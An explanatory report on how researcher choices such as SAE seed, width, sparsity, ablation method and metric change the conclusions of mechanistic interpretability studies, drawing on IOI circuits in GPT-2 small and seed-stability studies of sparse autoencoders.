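# How Methodological Choices Change the Results of Interpretability Research

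## What an interpretability study measures and which choices it leaves open

Interpretability is the area of machine learning that tries to explain what a neural network has learned and why it produces its outputs. Engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, so they cannot tell from the code how the trained network works. Mechanistic interpretability, a large part of the field, studies the computations inside the network directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern work back to pictures of what image networks detect, which are edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in deeper ones. It then covers a wave of studies between 2016 and 2019 that tested which linguistic information a model's internal state contains, followed by methods that extract thousands or millions of candidate concepts from language models.

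All of these methods turn numbers inside a network into a statement about the network. They require the researcher to make choices that no theory determines, such as the size of a dictionary, the prompt to compare against, or the score to report, and papers often don't discuss these choices. The sections below introduce the main methods and the choices each leaves open.

### Activations and features

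A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The model transforms these vectors layer by layer, and their values at any point are its activations. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, every layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. After the last layer, a transformer computes a raw score, the logit, for every token that could come next, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

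A single number in an activation vector rarely has a single meaning. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, with each feature as a direction in the activation space instead of a single number. These directions overlap, which does little harm as long as few features are active at once. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found a direction in a small model that was active almost only on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the logit for the "s" that often follows. They also found two more apostrophe directions, one for contractions such as "they'll" and one for contractions such as "don't". Whether the model has one apostrophe feature or three depends on how finely the method divides the space.

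### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that searches for such directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of numbers z, usually much longer than x and mostly zeros, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list. In the design that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the two steps are:

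z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z corresponds to one latent. A latent's encoder vector determines when the latent activates, and its decoder vector is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. A "feature" is the concept or direction in the model that researchers take a latent to represent. Training always produces latents, but this doesn't establish that a given latent matches something the model itself uses.

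Training minimizes a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and its rebuilt version. The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the sizes of all latent activations, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers usually describe the result by its width, which is the number of latents, and its L0, the average number of latents active on one token.

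The L1 penalty has a side effect that a small calculation shows. Take four latents whose decoder vectors have length one and stand at right angles to one another, and suppose that activations of 5, 3, 0.4 and 0.2 would rebuild x best. With λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest when every activation falls by λ/2, which gives 4.8, 2.8, 0.2 and 0. The penalty removes the weakest latent, as intended, but it also understates all the others. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a TopK activation function, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero:

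z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

The loss is then only the reconstruction error. With k = 2, the example gives 5, 3, 0 and 0. TopK also lets the researcher set L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it, but it forces the same number of active latents on every token, whether a comma or a rare technical term. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which applies SAEs to reasoning in large language models, uses TopK to avoid the shrinkage.

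Neither loss determines the right width or the right k. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still reveal no structure. The stated width can also overstate how many latents are in use. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents in their tests stopped activating altogether, compared with 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained with countermeasures. The researcher also chooses the layer, the training text, the learning rate and the random seed for the starting weights.

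### The indirect object task and the logit difference

Much of the evidence on method choices comes from one simple task on GPT-2 small, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named indirect object identification (IOI) in *Interpretability in the Wild*. For example, the next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" should be "Mary". John is the subject and appears twice, and Mary is the indirect object and appears once. A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that repeats, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates, most of them of the form "gave a drink to", with names from a list of 100. The flowers sentence is a variant of these templates.

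The logit difference measures performance on such a prompt as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, here Logit(Mary) − Logit(John). If the model gives Mary 15.0 and John 11.5, the logit difference is 3.5. A positive value means the model ranks Mary above John. Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John.

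Other measures of the same behaviour give quite different results. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the other name on 99.3% of the prompts, but the mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because much of the probability went to other words. An audit of the same model, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), puts its accuracy at 79.7%. Different prompts may explain part of the gap between 99.3% and 79.7%. Different scoring may also contribute, since a model can rank Mary above John and still rank a third word above both.

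### Patching, ablation and circuits

Activation patching tests which parts of a model matter for a behaviour. It uses two prompts that differ in one respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation, such as the output of a single MLP, with the saved value. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that MLP carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every component shows which ones affect the answer.

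On the IOI task, the corrupted prompt might read "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary bought flowers for", which reverses the right answer. Suppose that Logit(Mary) − Logit(John) is 3.5 on the original prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one. If patching one attention head from the original run into the corrupted run raises this difference to 0, the head has restored half of the gap between the two runs. A researcher could instead replace Mary with Alice, or all the names with new ones, and each of these corruptions isolates a different property of the prompt.

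The result also depends on whether a patch restores activations in the corrupted run or corrupts them in the original run. If the model needs two heads to answer correctly, restoring only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the answer. If either head is enough on its own, restoring one recovers the answer and corrupting one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat the two directions as different experiments, where restoring tests which activations are sufficient for a behaviour and corrupting tests which are necessary.

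Ablation removes a component's information instead of swapping in a specific alternative. The crudest form sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy and noted that zero is arbitrary, since later layers may rely on the component's average output. They used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Their reference prompts had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average preserved the information that some name stood in a given place but removed which name it was. Ablation can also understate a component's contribution. The three heads that copy the right name to the output look essential, but when Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated.

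A circuit is a subgraph of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. For IOI, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads, which covers 1.1% of the possible pairs of a head and a token position. They tested it by mean-ablating the heads outside the circuit and measuring the logit difference, which was 0.46 away from the full model's 3.56. They reported this as a faithfulness of 87%. Faithfulness thus compares the circuit alone with the whole model, and its value depends on the ablation and the metric.

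Different circuits for the same task can also have good faithfulness scores. A smaller version of the circuit, without the heads that act as substitutes and those that push against the right answer, came within 0.1 of the full model. When the same randomly chosen heads were knocked out of both the smaller circuit and the model, the two diverged, which showed that the smaller circuit was less complete than the original. However, a search for the most damaging knockouts found large discrepancies for both circuits, up to 3.09 for the original.

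### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. It computes a probability p = σ(w·x + b), where x is the activation vector, w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range 0 to 1. To test whether a model represents sentiment, a researcher could collect activations on film reviews, train w and b to separate positive reviews from negative ones, and measure accuracy on reviews the probe has not seen. High accuracy shows that sentiment can be read linearly from the activations, but not that the model uses this information.

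The number of training examples matters because activation vectors are long. In Pythia-70M, which Cunningham and colleagues studied, each residual stream vector has 512 entries. With 200 reviews, a probe of that size can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even random ones, and infinitely many weight vectors will do so. Regularization, a penalty on large weights, determines which one the probe learns, and the researcher also chooses its strength. A much narrower kind of probe uses only one SAE latent. Gao and colleagues trained such probes for 61 yes-or-no tasks and kept the best latent for each, to test whether their SAEs had recovered the features one would expect.

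### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists ran into the problem of open choices earlier. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions an analyst makes while collecting and analysing data, such as when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude and which conditions to compare. In about 30 articles on reaction times, they found cut-offs for a response that was "too slow" ranging from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these cut-offs is plainly wrong, so an analyst can choose the one that gives a publishable result.

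"False-Positive Psychology" (Simmons et al., 2011) simulated 15,000 experiments in which no real effect existed, so a test at the 5% level should have given a false positive 5% of the time. Letting researchers choose between two outcome measures, or average them, raised the rate to 9.5%. Letting them add ten observations per group when the first test was not significant gave a rate of 7.7%. Combining four such freedoms gave 60.7%. The paper also reports a real experiment with 20 students, in which flexible but legitimate-looking analysis produced statistically significant evidence (p = 0.040) that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people nearly a year and a half younger.

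One answer is to run every defensible analysis and report them all, which Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed as "multiverse analysis" in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They reanalyzed a reported finding, from a study of 275 women, that fertility affected religiosity differently in single women and in women with partners (p = 0.012). They listed five choices in preparing the data, including which days of the cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is dating one partner counts as single. These choices gave 180 combinations, of which 120 were consistent, and only 7 of the 120 gave a significant result. Steegen and colleagues acknowledge that somebody must still decide which options are reasonable. Where possible, they took theirs from earlier papers by the original team. Multiverse analysis has since spread well beyond psychology, and Short et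 al. (2026) have written a guide to it for several disciplines.

Each complete set of choices is a specification. In 2020, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published the specification curve, a graph that displays the results of many specifications together. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) adapts it to circuits in GPT-2 small. The upper part of the graph shows the results of all specifications in order, and the lower part marks which options produced each result, so a reader can see whether one choice accounts for most of the spread.

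The parallel with psychology is incomplete. The false positives that Simmons and colleagues described came from chance patterns in small samples, and a larger sample would reveal them. An interpretability researcher has access to the whole model and can run it on as many prompts as the budget allows, but two specifications may still give different results. Sometimes this happens because they measure different things, as when one corrupted prompt changes a name and another changes the order of the names.

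### What counts as a changed conclusion

Nearly every change of method shifts some number slightly. In this report, a choice flips a conclusion when it changes what a paper would claim: the features it lists, the circuit it identifies for a behaviour, its ranking of methods or components, or its answer to a yes-or-no question. For example, one of Mahale's two most frequent findings places the IOI behaviour in the early layers of a model, and the other places it in the late layers of the same model.

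For lists and circuits the usual yardstick is the Jaccard index, the size of the overlap of two sets divided by the size of their union:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. If two circuits each have 100 edges (connections between two components) and share 50 of them, they contain 100 + 100 − 50 = 150 different edges together, so the index is 50/150, or 0.33. This is lower than the 50% a reader might expect because the denominator includes the edges that only one circuit contains.

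Chance overlap is tiny in a large graph. Mahale counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, and two random selections of 100 of them would have an index of about 0.0015 on average, so 0.33 is far above chance even though each circuit lacks half of the other's edges. A difference in size also lowers the index. If a circuit of 100 edges lies entirely inside another of 400, the index is only 0.25, although the two agree on every edge of the smaller one.

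## The random seed of a sparse autoencoder

The seed determines the random weights that an SAE starts training from. Researchers rarely discuss it, because if a model has a definite set of features and the SAE finds them, the seed shouldn't matter. Two runs that differ only in their seed would end with the same latents in a different order. Some uses of SAEs depend on this. A researcher who wants to list every feature of a model, for example to verify that it will never lie, needs a list that stays the same when someone retrains the SAE.

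Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, first released in January 2025. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for each SAE, so only the starting weights differed. Two such SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the share was 30%.

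### Matching the latents of two runs

Reordering an SAE's latents, along with their encoder and decoder vectors, doesn't change its output, so latent 7 in one run has no particular relation to latent 7 in another. Paulo and Belrose therefore paired latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose latent a₁ has a similarity of 0.9 to b₁ and 0.8 to b₂, while a₂ has a similarity of 0.85 to b₁ and 0.1 to b₂. Pairing a₁ with its nearest neighbour b₁ leaves a₂ with b₂, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, for a total of 1.65.

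They ran the algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. A latent counts as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. The similarities fell into two groups, close counterparts and nearly unrelated pairs, so a cut-off between them is reasonable. The average similarity was 0.72 where the two matchings agreed on the partner and 0.33 where they disagreed.

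A simpler method matches each latent to its most similar latent in the other SAE and lets several latents have the same partner. Paulo and Belrose found that this hardly changed the shared fraction. It also takes much less time and memory. EleutherAI, the research group where both work, reported in an earlier blog post that the Hungarian algorithm took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory for SAEs with 131,000 latents. In the same post, the shared fraction for a pair of 32,768-latent SAEs was 53%, not 42%, for the same layer and threshold. This difference of 11 percentage points between accounts of nearly the same experiment is a reason to treat both figures as approximate.

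Training more SAEs with different seeds yields counterparts for some of the unmatched latents, but only slowly. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and compared every pair. About 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The unmatched share fell as SAEs were added, but a curve that levels off above zero fit this decline much better than one that falls to zero, so some latents may stay unmatched even after many more runs.

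Many of the unmatched latents look meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent and then use the explanation to guess which texts activate it. The score is the fraction of correct guesses, and the average was 0.72. One latent, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865. Its closest partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short character groups inside longer words. Latents shared by more seeds scored higher on average, but a researcher who trains one SAE will still miss some interpretable latents that another seed would have produced.

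### Width, sparsity and training length

Paulo and Belrose changed one training setting at a time. The overlap between seeds fell as the width or k increased and rose with longer training. It was roughly constant across the model's middle layers and lower in the earliest layers and the last one.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the same dependence latent by latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64, and again varied only the starting weights. For each latent i in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The reappearance rate is this count X divided by the number of comparisons:

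p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / 95

A latent with a match in 76 of the other SAEs therefore has a rate of 0.8. Gerasimov and colleagues call latents stable if their rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Most latents had rates near 0 or 1, and the average was about 0.75. This average is also the expected share of latents with a match in a single other run, so it can be compared with the 42% of Paulo and Belrose, although it uses only decoder vectors and comes from a different model and a narrower SAE.

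Latents were less stable at higher k. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised k from 32 to 80, the unstable share went from 5.3% to 11.8% and the stable share from 61.9% to 49.9%. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a much steeper drop at higher values of k. After a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256. Between 10 million and 10 billion training tokens, the unstable share in the GPT-2 experiment fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

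The effect of width was less uniform than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536, the unstable share rose from 6.2% to 46.8% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 21.9% to 8.8% in layer 4 of GPT-2. In layer 18 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the unstable share stayed at or below 2%, but the stable share fell from 68.1% to 50.9%. Paulo and Belrose drew their width curve from Pythia-160M, so its slope may differ in other models.

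### Why reported overlaps range from 30% to over 90%

According to Paulo and Belrose, earlier studies by Leask and colleagues and by Braun and colleagues found that GPT-2 SAEs with different seeds share more than 90% of their latents. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on GPT-2 small, compared each latent with its nearest neighbour in a second run, and reported that the two runs learned similar features. Paulo and Belrose point out that the earlier SAEs were narrower than theirs and used ReLU instead of TopK.

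Width can explain only part of this gap. About 26,000 of the 46,080 latents in the SAEs of Braun and colleagues were still in use after training, which isn't far from the 32,768 latents in the Pythia experiment. Architecture is the more likely cause. Paulo and Belrose trained several kinds of SAE on GPT-2 and found more overlap with ReLU and an L1 penalty than with TopK, even at the same sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on layer 7 of GPT-2 with 16,384 latents. In the table below, explained variance is the fraction of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

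| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary for several values of k) | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

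At about 60 active latents per token, the ReLU SAE is far more stable than the TopK SAE but reconstructs the activations less well. The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents reconstructs them about as well as the TopK SAE with 32 and is still more stable.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained seven kinds of SAE with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They scored the SAEs by the average cosine similarity, ignoring signs, in the best one-to-one matching of decoder vectors. TopK SAEs scored 0.82 and standard ReLU SAEs 0.47. On Gemma 2 2B, the scores were 0.79 and 0.57.

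The low ReLU scores come partly from latents that rarely or never activate. These latents have little in common across runs, and an average over the whole dictionary includes them. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest agreement for each architecture. For ReLU on Pythia, this meant the strongest sparsity penalty they tried, which may have left many latents unused. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that revives dead latents, which could be why their ReLU SAEs look so stable. The ranking of architectures by seed stability thus depends on how a study trains and counts rarely active latents.

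The measures also differ, since Song and colleagues report a mean similarity and Paulo and Belrose report the share of latents above a threshold of 0.7. A mean of 0.82 is compatible with 100% of the latents passing that threshold, if every pair has a similarity of 0.82, or with 60% passing, if 60% of the pairs are identical and the rest have a similarity of 0.55. The counts that Song and colleagues published allow a rough conversion. Of 16,383 matched pairs from their TopK SAEs, 83% had a similarity above 0.58, so at most 83% exceed 0.7, and the mean of 0.82 implies that at least about 54% do. The conversion alone therefore doesn't bring the result down to 42%. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to agree, and their SAEs were twice as wide and read the output of an MLP instead of the residual stream.

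Reporting several measures is one way to avoid the ambiguity. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three: the mean similarity to the nearest neighbour, the fraction of latents whose nearest neighbour exceeds 0.7, and a stricter fraction that requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree. All three compare directions, not their effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore also tests whether ablating each of two matched latents changes the model's output in the same way. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

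Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect agreement among TopK SAEs. A dictionary A meets the spark condition at sparsity k if two different lists of activations, f and f′, each with at most k non-zero entries, never produce the same output:

Af = Af′ only if f = f′

According to a theorem adapted from Hillar and Sommer (2015), two dictionaries are identical except for the order and scale of their latents if both meet this condition and exactly reproduce the same suitable set of examples with at most k active latents on each. In a synthetic test with 16 known features and k = 3, the TopK latents matched the true features with a mean similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU.

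The theorem's conditions are far from those of a real SAE. TopK SAEs on language models do not reconstruct activations exactly, as the explained variance of 0.892 in the table shows. The theorem also uses k·C(n,k)² examples, where n is the width and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from n. That is 940,800 examples for the synthetic test, which used 50,000, and about 10¹³³ for an SAE with 16,384 latents and k = 20. The theorem guarantees that this many well-chosen examples are enough, but not that all of them are necessary. Song and colleagues describe the agreement on language models as an empirical result, not a guarantee.

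Another of their synthetic tests shows that runs can learn different latents even when each run's latents closely match the true features. They trained a TopK SAE with 160 latents on data with 80 true features. Its latents matched the true features with a similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between two runs was only 0.77. With twice as many latents as features, several latents can fit the same feature about equally well, and different runs learn different ones.

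### What the unstable latents contribute

A latent that appears in one run but not the next matters more if the SAE relies on it. Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much SAEs rely on these unstable latents by removing latents from the reconstruction. Unstable latents activated on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance, while removing the stable ones reduced it substantially. The same pattern held when they inserted the reduced reconstruction into GPT-2 and measured next-token prediction.

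Stable and unstable latents also tend to respond to different things. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of automatic explanations of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable latents, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable latent responds to words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Using only the explanations, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy on 100 test cases.

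How often a feature activates explains part of this. In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, the matched pairs that activated least often had a mean similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for those that activated most often. They warn that rare features can still be important, since the features for a minority group or a language with little training text may be among the least consistent. An average over ordinary text, such as the loss measurement in GPT-2, gives little weight to such cases. A small average effect is good evidence that an SAE's overall reconstruction changes little with the seed, but weaker evidence that the seed doesn't affect a rare behaviour that depends on a few latents.

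Stability across seeds distinguishes learned structure from structure that only looks meaningful. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no latents were stable across seeds. Automatic explanations of these latents could still score well, so an interpretable description of a latent does not replace checking whether it reappears in a second training run.

### Different directions in the same space

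A latent without a counterpart need not stand for something that the other SAE missed. Take a space with three dimensions and let dictionary A consist of its axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Let dictionary B consist of these three vectors:

b₁ = (2, 1, 2)/3

b₂ = (−2, 2, 1)/3

b₃ = (1, 2, −2)/3

Like the axes, the vectors in B have length one and are at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity between an axis and a vector in B is one of that vector's entries, so the highest value is 2/3, or 0.67. At a threshold of 0.7, no vector in B matches an axis. The measure that Song and colleagues use would still give an agreement of 0.67, because it ignores signs and each vector in B can be paired with a different axis, where its entry is 2/3 or −2/3. Both dictionaries also span the whole space. For example, the point (3, 0, 0) is three times the first axis and also equals 2b₁ − 2b₂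 + b₃.

In the example, dictionary A describes (3, 0, 0) with one vector, while B needs all three, one of them with a negative weight that an SAE does not allow. If the data lie along the axes, A is sparser and the training loss favours it. But if the data are spread across the space without preferred directions, the loss favours neither dictionary strongly, and the starting weights can determine which one the SAE learns.

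Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this ambiguity in GPT-2. The effective rank of the unstable decoder vectors, which measures how many dimensions they fill, was 59% to 65% of the full 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. The main directions of the unstable latents in one run captured the unstable latents of other runs about as well as those of the same run. A classifier trained to recognize unstable latents from their decoder vectors in one SAE also worked about equally well on another. These results indicate that the unstable latents of different runs lie in the same region of the space even though they rarely match one by one.

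This region is still large. A random subspace with 59% of the dimensions would capture about 59% of the variance of vectors spread evenly in all directions, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. It is more informative that one run's subspace fits another run almost as well as it fits its own run.

To check that this kind of ambiguity can produce unstable latents, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrestricted directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 features in nearly every run. The latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared in only about 25% of other runs, although the plane was recognizable across seeds. They don't claim that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

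Where this explanation holds, a study can get a reproducible result by describing the subspace instead of single latents. In a different setting, *PhysSAE* (2026) trained three SAEs on each of several networks that solve physics equations. The matched latents had a mean similarity of only about 0.35 across SAE seeds, but a measure of where the causal effects are concentrated was stable across seeds of the physics network. This is not direct evidence that the measure would also be stable across SAE seeds.

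### The shared seed in Gemma Scope

Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on many layers of its Gemma 2 models. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between SAEs on adjacent layers, which would be useful for following a feature through a model, and reported that the method worked. Paulo and Belrose later learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed. They think the positive result probably depends on the shared seed.

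SAEs trained on adjacent layers begin with identical weights if they have the same size and seed. They also train on similar activations, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Latents with the same index may therefore end up similar, and a matching algorithm would then pair them whether or not the model carries one feature from layer to layer. Matching SAEs trained from different seeds would distinguish shared initialization from a shared feature.

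Gerasimov and colleagues, who include Balagansky, later found in GPT-2 that most latents with a close match in the next layer also reappeared across seeds. This gives the original finding some support, since one would expect it if part of the matching reflects the model, but it doesn't show how much of the agreement in Gemma Scope came from the shared starting point.

### Proposed remedies

Archetypal SAEs tie each decoder vector to reference points derived from the training data, which leaves the starting weights less room to influence the outcome. Fel and colleagues (2025) reported that this restriction produced more stable dictionaries on image models. *Aligned Training* (2026) disputes that the restriction caused the gain, citing concurrent work by the same team in which the gain came from a shared initialization. Shared initialization is also a confounding factor in Gemma Scope. Gerasimov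 and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text and left them out of their comparison.

*Aligned Training* proposes a different restriction, which requires the product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors to equal one. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents, this made dictionaries from different seeds more similar throughout training. Gerasimov and colleagues reduced the number of unstable latents by giving more weight in the loss to errors in directions where the activations vary little, but this made the reconstruction much worse.

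Ensembling combines runs without trying to make them agree. Gadgil and colleagues (2025) proposed two ways to do this. Bagging joins the latents of several independently trained SAEs, while boosting trains each new SAE on the error left by the previous ones. An ensemble collects interpretable latents that any single run would miss, and Paulo and Belrose's nine-seed experiment suggests there are many of them. However, the combined dictionary grows with every run, and joining the runs doesn't show which latents are reproducible.

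Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and estimated how often each remaining latent reappeared across the runs. They used the 16,384 most frequent latents to initialize a new SAE, which they trained briefly on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE had fewer unstable latents when they pooled more source SAEs, and its explained variance was close to that of a standard SAE. On an SAE benchmark, its scores rose from 0.818 to 0.850 for automatic explanations and from 0.656 to 0.673 for detecting concepts with a single latent. Two scores for targeted changes to the model's behaviour fell, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090.

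Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from the least reproducible latents. After the same short training, it did worse than an SAE that started from random weights. Even the dictionary of frequent latents was not fully stable, since some of its latents drifted towards less reproducible directions during this training. The researchers take this drift as a sign that such directions help reconstruction and are not random artifacts. They also note that their method needs several complete training runs, and that they have not shown that a single run could reach the same stability without losing reconstruction quality.

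Researchers who can train only one SAE can use the check in *Neighbor Crowding*, which takes less compute. Six statistics from a single SAE predicted, with an AUROC of 0.869, which of its latents were stable across seeds. A randomly chosen stable latent therefore ranked above a randomly chosen unstable one about 87% of the time. The predictor transferred to an SAE from another seed with almost no loss of accuracy. However, training such a predictor still requires labels from several SAEs, and the result comes from k = 64, where most latents are stable.

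## The width and sparsity of a sparse autoencoder

Researchers usually leave the seed to chance, but they choose an SAE's width and sparsity. Both settings affect which latents the SAE learns. Width is the number of latents, and L0 is the average number active on a token. An SAE with 1,000 latents has little room for a separate latent for every common first name, while one with 100,000 has plenty. A low L0 favours such specific latents, because one of them can replace several general ones. SAEs trained with different seeds often share fewer latents as they get wider, but width and L0 would affect the latents even if every seed gave the same result.

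### Feature splitting

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that a single latent for base64 text, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, split into three latents in a larger SAE. One responded to letters, one to digits and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. They called this feature splitting. A year later, Templeton and colleagues found that a larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. A wider SAE can therefore divide existing concepts more finely or add new ones.

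Splitting is often harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that respond to the first letter of a word. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, they found one latent for words with a lowercase "l" and another for words with a capital "L". There was no single "starts with L" latent, but the two together covered the same words.

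To count such splits, Chanin and colleagues trained probes on the best k latents for each letter, with k from 1 to 15. They scored the probes with F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of true cases the probe finds). They counted a split if adding one more latent raised F1 by over 0.03. The second latent clearly raised F1 for "L" but barely raised it for "N". Splits were more common in SAEs with a lower L0.

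### Stitching a small SAE to a large one

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger SAEs mainly refine the latents of smaller ones or add information. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning that none can be divided into smaller ones. If SAEs found such a set, the dictionary would stop changing beyond a certain width.

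One study trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304 and the same sparsity penalty. As the width increased, the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. The study also used two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

Their method, SAE stitching, adds a latent from the large SAE to the small SAE and measures the error again. This is possible because an SAE's output is a sum with one contribution from each latent. Suppose an activation contains a "comma" direction with strength 3. If the small SAE doesn't represent this direction, its squared error is 9, and adding a comma latent with activation 3 reduces the error to 0. If the small SAE already represents the comma, the stitched output contains it twice and the error rises from 0 to 9. Leask and colleagues call latents that reduce the error novel latents and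 those that increase it reconstruction latents.

Testing every combination would take too much computation, so the researchers sorted latents by cosine similarity. On GPT-2, they counted a latent as novel if its decoder vector had a similarity below 0.7 to every decoder vector in the smaller SAE, since adding such latents tended to reduce the error. On Gemma 2 2B, a cut-off of 0.4 worked. The number of novel latents thus depends on a threshold that the researchers chose by inspecting the data.

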